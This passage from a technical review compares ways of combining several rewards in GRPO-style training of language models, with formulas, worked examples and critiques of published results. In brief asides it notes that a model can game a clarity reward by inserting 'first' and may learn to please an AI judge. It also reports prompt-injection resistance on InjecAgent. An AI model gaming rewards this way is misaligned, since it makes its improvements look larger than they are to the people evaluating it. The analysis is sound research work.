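| Constant | same, hypervolume-guided | 82.5% | 683 | 95.5% |
| Constant | fixed, efficiency | 83.7% | 650 | 97.0% |
| Constant | same, hypervolume-guided | 84.0% | 731 | 96.7% |
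| Falling | fixed, accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| Falling | fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| Falling | fixed, efficiency | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
| Falling | gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |

The hypervolume-guided rule improved all three measures in only one of the three pairs. If Lu and colleagues used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the differences are due to chance, so two otherwise identical runs can differ by nearly two points in accuracy and 80 tokens in length. With REINFORCE and RLOO, two related algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, the rule improved all three measures in three of six pairs. But for REINFORCE, Lu and colleagues trained each version three times and reported the run that converged fastest.

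The gradient-based rule's advantage over fixed weights may come as much from the learning-rate schedule, which seems to have handicapped the fixed weights, as from the changing weights. In its own setup, the rule matched the best accuracy of the fixed weights with answers about 180 tokens shorter. But fixed weights favouring efficiency did practically as well as the rule when the learning rate was constant, with 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and 97.0% clarity. With RLOO, the same fixed weights and a constant learning rate gave higher accuracy than the rule (83.0% against 82.0%) and shorter answers (565 tokens against 701), although clarity was slightly lower.

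It reached its best results after about 63 steps on average, compared with 70 for fixed weights. But each run took about 24 hours, against 14 for the hypervolume-guided rule on the same hardware.

The clarity scores are weak evidence that the reasoning is easier to follow, because a model can earn the reward by adding the word "first". Lu and colleagues did not use a held-out measure of clarity. They also report that neither rule helped much with Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy consistently fell as their answers got shorter.

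### Limits with a learned multiplier

A developer may find it easier to state a target, such as "at least 99% of answers in the right format", than to choose a weight. Girgis and colleagues build this into GRPO. Each constraint has a cost $C_k$, which is 1 if an answer violates it and 0 otherwise, and an allowed violation rate $d_k$. With $J_R$ for the average main reward and $J_{C_k}$ for the violation rate, training looks for

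$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\bigl(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\bigr)$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $\lambda_k$ is a multiplier, a weight that training adjusts. When violations exceed the allowed rate, $\lambda_k$ rises and the penalty grows. When they fall below it, $\lambda_k$ shrinks and the other goals regain influence. In their version, the multipliers and the weight on the main reward, $\lambda_R$, always add up to 1.

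This only works if raising a multiplier has the intended effect. With summed GRPO, the total is $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$, and one standard deviation of term $j$ has a coefficient of $\lambda_j\sigma_j/\sigma_S$ in the advantage. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers, changing $\lambda_k$ changes the coefficient of every other term as well:

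$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda_k}\left(\frac{\lambda_j\sigma_j}{\sigma_S}\right) = \frac{\lambda_j\sigma_j}{\sigma_S^3}\,\text{Cov}(S, C_k)$$

The covariance is usually negative, since a violation lowers the total, so raising one multiplier normally weakens the other terms.

In this example, a reward and two constraints are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The multipliers can change freely instead of adding up to 1, which isolates this effect. When all three multipliers are 1, the coefficients are 0.85, 0.51 and 0.17. Raising the first constraint's multiplier to 3 changes them to 0.48, 0.87 and 0.10. The second constraint loses over 40% of its influence although its multiplier hasn't changed. It may then be violated more often, which will raise its multiplier and weaken the first constraint.

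Girgis and colleagues claim that the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints also change. This can happen over a whole batch, because the first multiplier only affects groups in which some answers violate the first constraint. Within a single group the relative weights stay fixed, so in the example the reward's coefficient remains five times as large as the second constraint's.

The proposed solution is to normalise each reward separately and use the multipliers as the weights. The multipliers must still sum to 1, so raising one leaves less for the others, but they no longer affect each other through $\sigma_S$.

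They first compared the two versions on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with each violation allowed at a rate of 1%. With the summed version, violations dropped almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small, and learning was less stable across five runs. With separate normalisation, the agent used the violations it was allowed. In a further test with fixed weights, a weight of just 0.01 on lava made the agent avoid it almost completely with the summed version. The cancellation seen with the length weight would explain this. If every attempt in a group reaches the goal, only the lava penalty varies, so its weight cancels out.

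The second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path. The main reward covered progress and comfort. The limits required the model to avoid collisions, stay on the road and drive in the right direction 99% of the time. The benchmark multiplies its safety terms, so a single violation usually reduces a scene's score to zero. The second column of scores comes from harder, synthetic scenes.

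| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Fixed equal weights, summed | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Fixed equal weights, normalised separately | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Fixed tuned weights, summed | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Fixed tuned weights, normalised separately | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Limits, summed | 0.743 | 0.436 |
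| Limits, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Limits, with PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Separate normalisation did better in every pair, but the limits made a larger difference. Every version with fixed weights was worse than the starting model. The best version kept the car on the road in 92.8% of real scenes, below the 99% target, and made less progress along the route than the summed version with limits.

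The third experiment is closest to the length problem. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, Girgis and colleagues made brevity the main reward and set constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. They required the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer 75%, 90% and 95% of questions correctly, respectively. The table gives the share of correct test answers and their average length in tokens.

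| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| Limits, summed | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Limits, normalised separately | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |
| Limits, with PPO | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |

After GDPO training, the largest model wrote very short answers and was no more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter model. A strong model solves many problems on every attempt. In those groups of attempts, often only the brevity reward varies, so GDPO's fixed weight and summed GRPO's division both keep pushing the model towards shorter answers. A learned multiplier that normalisation does not cancel can reduce that push when overall correctness drops, which probably explains the gain of 12 to 16 points.

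The comparison is somewhat unfair to GDPO because Girgis and colleagues don't report its weights and didn't test it with a conditioned length reward, which its designers used to deal with this problem. The limits held only on the training problems. On the test problems, accuracy was 4 to 10 points below the required level.

Other projects swap the roles and put the limit on length. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises the task reward while keeping the average answer within a budget of $B$ tokens, by subtracting $\lambda(L-B)/B$ from the reward for an answer of length $L$. *Leash* (2025) applies the same principle to a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a target of 4,000 tokens, the same number as in the GDPO experiments. But a budget for the average is much more flexible than a limit for every answer. With an average of 4,000 tokens, if half the answers use 1,000, the rest can average 7,000.

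### Weight, condition or limit

A weight makes sense when a developer would accept a little less of one goal for more of another, and the two rewards usually vary within the same groups. Adequacy and fluency in translation meet both conditions, since each has some value without the other and most translations of a sentence differ in both. A weight works poorly for a reward that the model can quickly earn in full, as happened with the 4,000-token limit.

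Making a reward conditional is suitable when the reward has no value on its own, as with the brevity of a wrong answer. The condition needs a reliable check for each answer, and the model has to pass that check fairly often. In the driving experiment, using the benchmark score as the reward in effect made progress and comfort conditional on meeting every safety rule at once, and the model ended up worse than it started. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the model getting no useful signal whenever it broke a rule.

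A limit suits goals measured over many answers, such as an average length or a maximum error rate. The model can still learn from answers that violate the limit. It is hard to choose a limit that the model can meet. If the model can't meet it, the multiplier keeps rising and takes weight from the other goals. Girgis and colleagues warn that training can then stall, so they chose a different correctness target for each model size.

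None of these methods corrects a flawed measure, but a constraint can reduce the harm it does. Suppose a developer required 90% of answers to pass the clarity check that looks for words like "first". A model could still meet the target by adding those words without making its answers clearer. But once 90% of answers passed, the multiplier would fall, weakening the incentive to add more, whereas a fixed positive weight would keep rewarding the added words until every answer contained them.

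## Rewards that are already satisfied or that move together

A learned multiplier on a reward shrinks once the model meets that reward's target. Per-reward normalisation does not reduce the reward's weight in this way, and the rare answer that misses a nearly satisfied reward gets a large penalty.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem. Seven have the right format and score 1, and one scores 0. The format advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, as in the earlier group with one wrong answer. Four of the eight answers are correct, including the badly formatted one, so the correctness advantages are +1 and −1. Adding the two advantages gives the badly formatted correct answer −1.65 and each wrong answer −0.62. Training therefore discourages the badly formatted correct answer more than twice as strongly as a wrong one. Summed GRPO gives all five of these answers −0.77.

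He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that a satisfied reward keeps its full share of the update under GDPO, which would be half with two rewards. This overstates the problem for right-or-wrong rewards, which seldom vary within a group once the model has learned to satisfy them. Small groups also reduce the problem. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) note in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, with four answers per prompt, the standard deviation of such a reward is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it varies at all.

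Graded rewards are more troublesome, since they vary a little in almost every group. He and colleagues give an example with four answers. One reward is nearly constant, with deviations of ±0.05 that are only noise, and the other separates one good answer from the rest. Normalisation scales the noise up to ±1.41 and gives the good answer +1.73 on the second reward. If the good answer gets −1.41 on the first reward, its total is 0.32, while the answer that gets +1.41 has a total of 0.84.

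### Shrinking or amplifying a satisfied reward

SAW, short for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, came out in June 2026. It weights each normalised reward by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, both taken over the whole batch. With $K$ rewards, the weight is

$$\omega_k = K\,\frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(r_k)}{\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r_k)}$$

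The weights change at every step. For a right-or-wrong reward with success rate $p$, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which falls towards zero as the model improves and $p$ approaches 1.

Saturation-aware reweighting, published in August 2026 in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, uses the distance to the maximum instead:

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r_k) - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

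The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly a mastered reward shrinks. At $\gamma = 0$ every factor is 1, and the method is the same as GDPO.

Zheng and colleagues recommend the opposite. Their method, DARA (Density-Aware Reward Aggregation), gives more weight to a reward that varies in few groups, so that its total signal over the batch matches that of the most active reward. To compute the weight, DARA divides the share of groups in which the most active reward varies by the share in which this reward varies, takes the square root, and caps the result.

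The next table applies these rules to the group of eight, assuming that 98% of answers in the batch have the right format and 50% are correct. It sets the weight on correctness to 1 and leaves out the final batch step. For DARA, it shows the uncapped version that treats positive and negative advantages alike.

| Method | Weight on format | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | Wrong, right format |
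|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 1 | 1.38 | −1.65 | −0.62 |
| SAW | 0.14 | 1.05 | 0.62 | −0.95 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 0.09 | 1.03 | 0.76 | −0.97 |
| DARA | 2.58 | 1.97 | −5.82 | −0.03 |

Any exponent above about 0.30 makes the advantage of the badly formatted correct answer positive. DARA makes that advantage far more negative and barely discourages the wrong answers. All three methods favour a reward that the model rarely earns over one that it earns half the time. They differ only in how they treat a reward that the model rarely misses.

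Whether to reduce the weight of a reward that is almost always satisfied depends on how much a miss matters. A stray formatting error is usually harmless, so shrinking its penalty makes sense. But if the reward records safety violations and 98% of conversations are safe, a saturation-aware weight reduces the penalty for the 2% that matter. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* acknowledges that its method has no constraint to preserve what the model has already learned.

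Both formulas also need a meaningful reward scale. Sarashina reached only 0.70 when trained on BLEURT alone, so saturation-aware reweighting would treat 30% of the range as room for improvement even if the model could not improve further. If a scorer runs from 0 to 100 but rates nearly every translation between 70 and 90, its coefficient of variation is low, and SAW treats the reward as mastered before the model has learned anything. Adding a constant to a reward also changes its SAW weight, which He and colleagues list as a limitation.

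### What SAW gained

He et al. tested SAW on the tool-calling task from the GDPO experiments, with the same two rewards. Adding SAW to GDPO raised overall accuracy on the BFCL-v4 benchmark from 33.8% to 34.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model scored 36.3% with plain summed GRPO, so 0.7 points of its 1.0-point gain only brought GDPO level with GRPO. Each figure is an average of four evaluations, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

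In tool calling, SAW mainly boosted a reward that the model had not yet learned. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps of summed GRPO, when the model had barely begun to learn the format. SAW gave format more weight, and the model learned it sooner. DARA does the same through a different mechanism. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for summed GRPO. The tool-calling results therefore can't show whether it is better to shrink or amplify a reward the model has already mastered.

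The two papers also report very different baseline scores. On BFCL-v4's fixed set of single-turn requests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 34.3% in He and colleagues' tests and 79.3% in Zheng and colleagues'. Both groups started from the same model and followed the same training recipe, so either the evaluations differed greatly or one of the baselines was poorly trained. A gain of 0.2 points means little next to a 45-point difference between baselines.

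SAW's second test was summarising Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and conciseness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. GDPO alone reached a total of 18.80, and adding SAW raised it to 19.07. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored the summaries in both training and testing, so we can't tell from this result whether the summaries improved or the model learned to write what Gemini scores highly.

SAW added less than 3% to the time for each training step, while Lu and colleagues' gradient-based weighting added 159% to 189% and scored about the same.

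### More accuracy, longer answers

Most of the evidence for reducing the weight of a reward the model has already mastered comes from mathematics tasks. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* trained Qwen2.5 models with rewards for correctness and length, and in some runs for format. Saturation-aware reweighting gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 11.5% to 16.5%, but AIME is a small test and each figure comes from one training run.

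These experiments used a graded length reward, which suits the method. For an answer of $L$ tokens, up to a limit of 4,000, the reward is $1 - (L/4000)^2$. An answer of 300 tokens gets 0.994 and one of 400 tokens gets 0.990. Both are close to the maximum, but GDPO magnifies the difference and keeps pushing for shorter answers. The all-or-nothing length reward in the GDPO paper's experiments did not favour shorter answers once they were within the limit.

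Another experiment compared several methods on DeepSeek-R1-7B, with a length reward that stayed at its maximum up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. Average accuracy covers four problem sets. The last two columns give the average rewards on separate evaluation problems.

| Training | Average accuracy | Tokens per answer | Correctness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 | 0.327 | 0.419 |
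| Summed GRPO | 33.2% | 834 | 0.296 | 0.973 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 | 0.510 | 0.927 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9% | 856 | 0.533 | 0.923 |

Both adaptive methods clearly beat GDPO on accuracy. This result is better evidence for SAW than He and colleagues' own, because it comes from a rival team and three training runs. Saturation-aware reweighting's 2.5-point lead over SAW is less certain, because it is based on two runs and scores varied by about two points between runs.

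However, the adaptive methods mostly changed the balance between the rewards. Compared with GDPO, saturation-aware reweighting gained 0.085 on correctness and lost 0.074 on length, so their total hardly changed. A developer who cares more about correct answers would welcome that trade, but might also get it by giving length a smaller fixed weight. The researchers tried four positive values of $\gamma$ and reported no comparable search over GDPO's weights. *CONCUR* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a smaller weight would be enough. In its experiments, halving the weight of the secondary rewards under GDPO gave lower average scores than either version of its own method on all three models. A smaller weight also can't change the order of answers in a group where only the secondary reward varies. SAW and saturation-aware reweighting can't either, although they make the resulting advantages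 smaller.

The comparison was least fair to summed GRPO, because its runs included an extra format reward and a KL penalty. The untrained model's score is also doubtful. It includes 50.0% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but in the GDPO experiments 85.6% of the same model's AIME answers ran past 4,000 tokens. If the true figure is much lower, more of the trained models improved on the untrained model than the reported scores show.

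On coding tasks, the reward for programs that run without errors was already satisfied. Saturation-aware reweighting raised the share of tests passed on three of four test sets, by up to 2.3 points, and lowered it on the fourth. Programs with errors became more common on three of the four sets, as expected when that reward loses weight.

### Covariance in the denominator

The other problem concerns rewards that rise and fall together. The variance of a sum of rewards is

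$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k \sum_{l \neq k} \sigma_k\,\sigma_l\,\rho_{kl}$$

and summed GRPO divides by its square root. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out what this means for an answer whose total is a given distance above the group's average. If the rewards are positively correlated, the denominator is larger and the advantage smaller. If they are opposed, the advantage is larger. They see this as useful, because it tempers the update when several rewards carry the same information. Their objection is that each correlation counts in proportion to the two rewards' standard deviations, so the reward with the largest scale controls the adjustment.

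CorrGRPO, published in September 2026, keeps the numerator and replaces the covariances with correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

Each reward has a correlation of 1 with itself, and a reward that doesn't vary in the group contributes zero. The numerator still contains the weighted sum, so the developer's weights keep their original proportions.

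In Hu and colleagues' example, two rewards correlate at 0.98. A third reward is nearly unrelated to them and has a much larger scale, so it accounts for 91% of the variance of the sum. CorrGRPO's denominator is 2.32 instead of 3.94, which makes every advantage in the group 1.7 times as large.

This doesn't stop one reward from dominating. Multiplying all the advantages by 1.7 leaves their correlations with the rewards unchanged, at 0.98 for the third reward and 0.31 for each of the others. Hu and colleagues prove that CorrGRPO always multiplies summed GRPO's advantages by one positive factor per group, so their order and signs stay the same. The least adequate of the four translations used earlier still has the highest advantage, though that advantage falls from 1.22 to 0.28. CorrGRPO doesn't help with a satisfied reward either. In the group of eight, the badly formatted correct answer still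 gets the same advantage as the wrong ones. CorrGRPO changes only how much each group counts, unlike SAW and saturation-aware reweighting, which change which answers training favours.

Summed GRPO gives the advantages in every group a standard deviation of 1, whatever the correlations between the rewards. CorrGRPO lets this standard deviation vary with the spread of the rewards, much as Dr. GRPO does. It divides Dr. GRPO's advantages by a factor that depends on the correlations. With a single reward this factor is 1, so CorrGRPO and Dr. GRPO give identical advantages.

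That factor may change very little. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a run on two rewards, one for programs that run without errors and one for programs that pass every test. The first levelled off between 0.92 and 0.96 while the second rose from 0.36 to 0.54. With these averages, taking 0.94 for the first reward, their formula gives a correlation that rises from 0.19 to 0.27 and a denominator that grows by less than 4%. Correlations within single groups may have changed more. The paper doesn't include a comparison with Dr. GRPO, which would show how much the correlations contribute.

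### CorrGRPO on code and tool calls

The coding experiments trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,641 problems with seven rewards, including ones for correct format and speed. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four test sets.

| Parameters | Untrained | Summed GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
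| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO had the best average at every model size. Its largest gain was on LeetCode problems, where the 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1%, compared with 16.2% after training with GDPO. Hu and colleagues also claim a better trade-off between correctness and speed, but one of the three results behind that claim comes from the smallest model, which solved only nine of the 228 LeetCode problems.

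The comparison may have been unfair to GDPO. Hu and colleagues build the weights into the rewards, with 0.6 for passing all tests and 0.05 each for format, syntax and compilation. Per-reward normalisation would then cancel these weights, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they were applied again afterwards. If they weren't, correct syntax counted as much as passing all tests in GDPO's runs.

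Using the same learning rate is also not neutral when one method changes the size of the update. With these small weights, CorrGRPO's advantages are less than a third the size of summed GRPO's unless some rewards are negatively correlated. The KL penalty's coefficient stays the same, so the penalty has relatively more influence. Hu and colleagues observed that CorrGRPO often preserved more variety in the model's outputs and suggest that this helped it explore. Smaller updates could have preserved that variety without any contribution from the correlations.

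Other changes to GRPO achieved much of the same gain. With the 7-billion-parameter model, CISPO and DAPO, two variants that alter the clipping, reached averages of 50.3% and 50.7%. Adding CorrGRPO raised CISPO to 51.6% and DAPO to 50.9%, but lowered GDPO from 48.9% to 48.2%. Hu and colleagues write that combining CorrGRPO with GDPO can amount to a common change of scale, because GDPO may already have given the rewards equal variance. They claim compatibility but no general benefit. Their derivation supports the stronger conclusion that the scaling factor in this combination is always the same for every answer in the batch, so it can't change the balance between answers, groups or rewards.

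The tool-calling experiments compared CorrGRPO only with summed GRPO. All three models got more calls entirely right with CorrGRPO, but the gains were three, one and one calls on a test with 71 scored examples. The gains of 1.1, 3.9 and 2.3 points on API-Bank, a separate benchmark, are better evidence.

CorrGRPO also did well at training agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On the InjecAgent benchmark, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 13.5% after training with summed GRPO. Both training rewards were 0 or 1 and had equal weights, so CorrGRPO had no difference in range to correct. The gain may have come from giving groups different weights, which Dr. GRPO would also do.

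### Removing the overlap

CorrGRPO leaves one effect of correlation untouched, which is that two rewards for the same quality count twice. Whitening addresses this directly. It transforms the normalised rewards into uncorrelated scores that stay as close as possible to the originals, and then adds those. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) applies it only among rewards that occur in the same task. Olaleye and colleagues study a version called WAS-PO, in which

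$$A_i = \mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\hat{\mathbf{A}}_i$$

before a final batch normalisation. Here $\hat{\mathbf{A}}_i$ holds the normalised rewards of answer $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards.

In the earlier example, two adequacy scorers agreed perfectly and a fluency scorer was unrelated to them. If the adequacy scorers instead correlate at 0.9, whitening lowers each one's correlation with the advantage from 0.87 to 0.80 and raises fluency's from 0.46 to 0.58. Adequacy still has more influence because it has two scores.

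Rewards often overlap in this way when some are conditioned on others. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the format and length rewards were zero unless the call earned a positive accuracy score, so all the rewards tended to rise and fall together. With three rewards, the terms they shared made up about half the variance of the unwhitened sum.

Whitening can also turn a reward into a penalty. If two rewards have weights $a$ and $b$, where $a > b$, whitening makes the smaller weight negative once their correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics run with those weights, the correctness and format rewards had a correlation of 0.98. Whitening changed the weights to 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

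On tool calling, WAS-PO earned a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, by nearly 4%. But its accuracy on held-out requests was slightly lower with three rewards, which could be chance, and about three percentage points lower with four, though Olaleye and colleagues evaluated only two runs with four. Besides whitening, WAS-PO normalises over the batch instead of within each group, so whitening may not be the cause of either result.

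## Rewards that conflict within a group

Like the methods before it, whitening adds the rewards into a single advantage for each answer. If an answer is the best in its group on one reward and the worst on another, that advantage can be close to zero, and its sign depends on the weights.

In the group of four translations used earlier, translation 1 is the most adequate and the least fluent, and translation 4 is the reverse. If the normalised adequacy and fluency rewards have weights of $w$ and $1-w$, translation 1 has a positive advantage only when $w$ is above 0.56, and translation 4 only when $w$ is below 0.49. The weights or scales can determine which of the two translations the model learns to imitate, but they can't remove the conflict between the rewards. CorrGRPO can't remove it either, because it only rescales the group as a whole.

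### Comparisons that don't depend on the weights

One answer Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Among the four translations, translation 2 dominates translation 3, and no other translation dominates another. One answer dominates another exactly when it has the higher weighted sum of rewards for every set of positive weights. Dominance doesn't change when a reward is rescaled in a way that preserves its order, such as by squaring a positive reward or taking its logarithm.

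Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, train a model on these comparisons alone. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 1, and program C passes only test 3. A dominates B, so their method, POLPO, raises the total probability of all rankings that place A above B. C can come anywhere in the ranking, so it has no effect on the update.

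They tried POLPO on a small policy that fills in a program for the game FizzBuzz, with one test for each number from 1 to 60. In every run, POLPO brought the policy to a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples. GRPO with the share of passed tests as its reward reached that level in only seven of 15 runs, even with 512,000 samples. In the version with divisors 3 and 11, GRPO's programs passed 98% of tests after 153,600 samples but almost never passed the test for 33, the only number in the range divisible by both. This task suits POLPO because only a program that passes every test counts as a success, so nobody has to decide how to weight the tests against each other.

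### Discarding answers on which the rewards disagree

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, keep GDPO's weighted sum but leave out conflicting answers:

1. GD²PO normalises each reward within the group. Let $z_{i,k}$ be the result for answer $i$ and reward $k$.
2. It sets an answer's advantage to zero if the rewards conflict. Under the hard rule, this means that some $z_{i,k}$ are positive and others negative. Under the soft rule, it means that the following ratio is no higher than a threshold $\tau$:

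$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k z_{i,k}\right|}{\sum_k \left|w_k z_{i,k}\right|}$$

3. It multiplies the remaining advantages by the share of the group's answers that it kept, so groups with many conflicts count for less.

The ratio is 1 when all the rewards agree and 0 when they cancel exactly. If two equally weighted rewards disagree, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the answer only when one normalised reward is more than three times the size of the other. A threshold of 0.8 keeps it only when one is more than nine times the size of the other. Both rules discard translations 1 and 4.

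When an answer's rewards almost cancel, discarding it changes little because its advantage was already close to zero. The filter matters more when one reward clearly outweighs the other. In the earlier group of eight mathematics answers, one correct answer had the wrong format. GD²PO removes that answer's large penalty, which seems sensible, but it also discards all four wrong answers because their format is slightly better than the group's average. Only the three correct, well-formatted answers remain, so the wrong ones no longer receive a negative advantage.

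Llama's English answers in the Japanese task scored high on readability and low on BLEURT, so the filter would also tend to exclude them. Training would then not reinforce these answers, but it wouldn't discourage them either.

### Recovering comparisons from discarded answers

A discarded answer may still be clearly better or worse than a particular other answer. Group Pareto-Dominance Policy Optimization, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *GPDPO*, uses these comparisons as follows:

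1. It applies GD²PO's hard rule and trains on the answers that remain, as GD²PO does.
2. It lists every pair in the group where one answer dominates the other and GD²PO discarded at least one of them.
3. For each answer $y$ in these pairs, it calculates $u(y)$, the average change in the log-probability of the answer's tokens since the model wrote it.
4. For each pair with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, it calculates the loss

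$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\bigl(\beta\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\bigr)$$

5. It averages this loss over all the pairs in the batch, multiplies it by $\lambda$ and adds it to the main loss. Only discarded answers receive an update from it.

Both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1 by default. The invented group below has two conflicting answers, B and C. The advantages are calculated without the batch step.

| Translation | Adequacy | Fluency | GDPO advantage | GD²PO advantage | Extra comparison in GPDPO |
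|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 1.81 | 0.90 | better than B |
| B | 8 | 4 | −0.48 | 0 | worse than A |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0.48 | 0 | better than D |
| D | 3 | 5 | −1.81 | −0.90 | worse than C |

GPDPO makes B, the adequate translation, less likely and C, the fluent one, more likely. Neither dominates the other, and the difference comes from the other answers that happened to be in their group. In the original group of four translations, no dominance pair includes a discarded answer, so GPDPO makes the same update as GD²PO.

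When training on a batch begins, every pair has the same loss, regardless of how much better one answer is. A tiny difference in a noisy score therefore counts as much as a large one.

### How often rewards conflict

If two graded rewards were unrelated and equally likely to fall on either side of the average, they would disagree on half of all answers, and three such rewards would disagree on three-quarters. Conflicts were much rarer in the tool-calling runs that Xu, Chen and colleagues analysed. GD²PO discarded 35,937 answers with two rewards and 58,689 with three, or about 9% and 14% of the 409,600 answers in each run. One likely reason is that a reward often has the same value for the whole group, and the rule treats such a reward as neutral.

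Liu, Liu and colleagues found that how conflicts change during training depends on the task. In tool calling, conflicts faded early for some models and lasted longer for others, and adding a third reward made them more common at the start. When the two rewards were helpfulness and harmlessness, conflicts persisted throughout training. They were also more frequent with eight answers per prompt than with four.

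Whether an answer counts as conflicting also depends on the rest of the group. Xu, Chen and colleagues kept a set of answers fixed and enlarged the groups from four answers to 64. This changed the filter's decision for 16% of the fixed answers when there were two rewards and 27% when there were three.

The filter also discards good answers. Between 23% and 27% of the answers it removed contained exactly the right tool calls. This can happen because the length reward is higher for longer reasoning, up to 512 words. A correct call after brief reasoning can score above average on correctness but below average on length, and the hard rule then discards it, however small the weight on length. The soft rule takes the weights into account. If the normalised rewards are 1 for correctness and −1 for length, with weights of 1 and 0.1, the ratio is 0.82 and the rule keeps the answer.

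With two rewards, 88% of the discarded answers dominated or were dominated by at least one other answer in their group. But 44% were always the worse answer in such pairs and only 14% were always the better one, so GPDPO's extra loss discourages discarded answers more often than it encourages them. In the GPDPO run, 56% of the recovered pairs were tied on correctness and differed only in length, so these comparisons just favoured longer reasoning.

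### Small gains over GDPO

Both papers tested their methods on API-Bank, a tool-calling benchmark. The table gives the share of correct calls reported in the GPDPO paper. Each figure comes from one training run.

| Model | Rewards | Summed GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2 | 60.5% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 64.8% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 59.8% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
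| Qwen3 4B | 3 | 64.2% | 62.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |

GPDPO is best in every row, but out of 597 questions it leads the next-best method by five to 15 in three rows and by only three in the other. When Liu, Liu and colleagues repeated each of their own API-Bank runs five times, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 1 and 8 points, depending on the method and model, so single runs aren't enough to show gains this small.

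The extra loss is also weak, which is another reason for caution. With the default settings and the published number of pairs, its initial push on a discarded answer is only about a hundredth as strong as that of a typical advantage. The best evidence for dominance is an ablation in which ranking the pairs by total reward instead lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 61.8%, but that too was a single run.

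GD²PO's own results are averages over five runs. With the soft rule, it beat GDPO in all six combinations of model and rewards, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Each gain is less than 1.5 times its standard error, so only their consistent direction suggests a real effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues also trained on half of the answers in each group. Accuracy was 61.8% with the half that had the least conflict and 60.7% with the half that had the most. GDPO reached 61.6% using all the answers. Conflicting answers were evidently almost as useful for training as the others.

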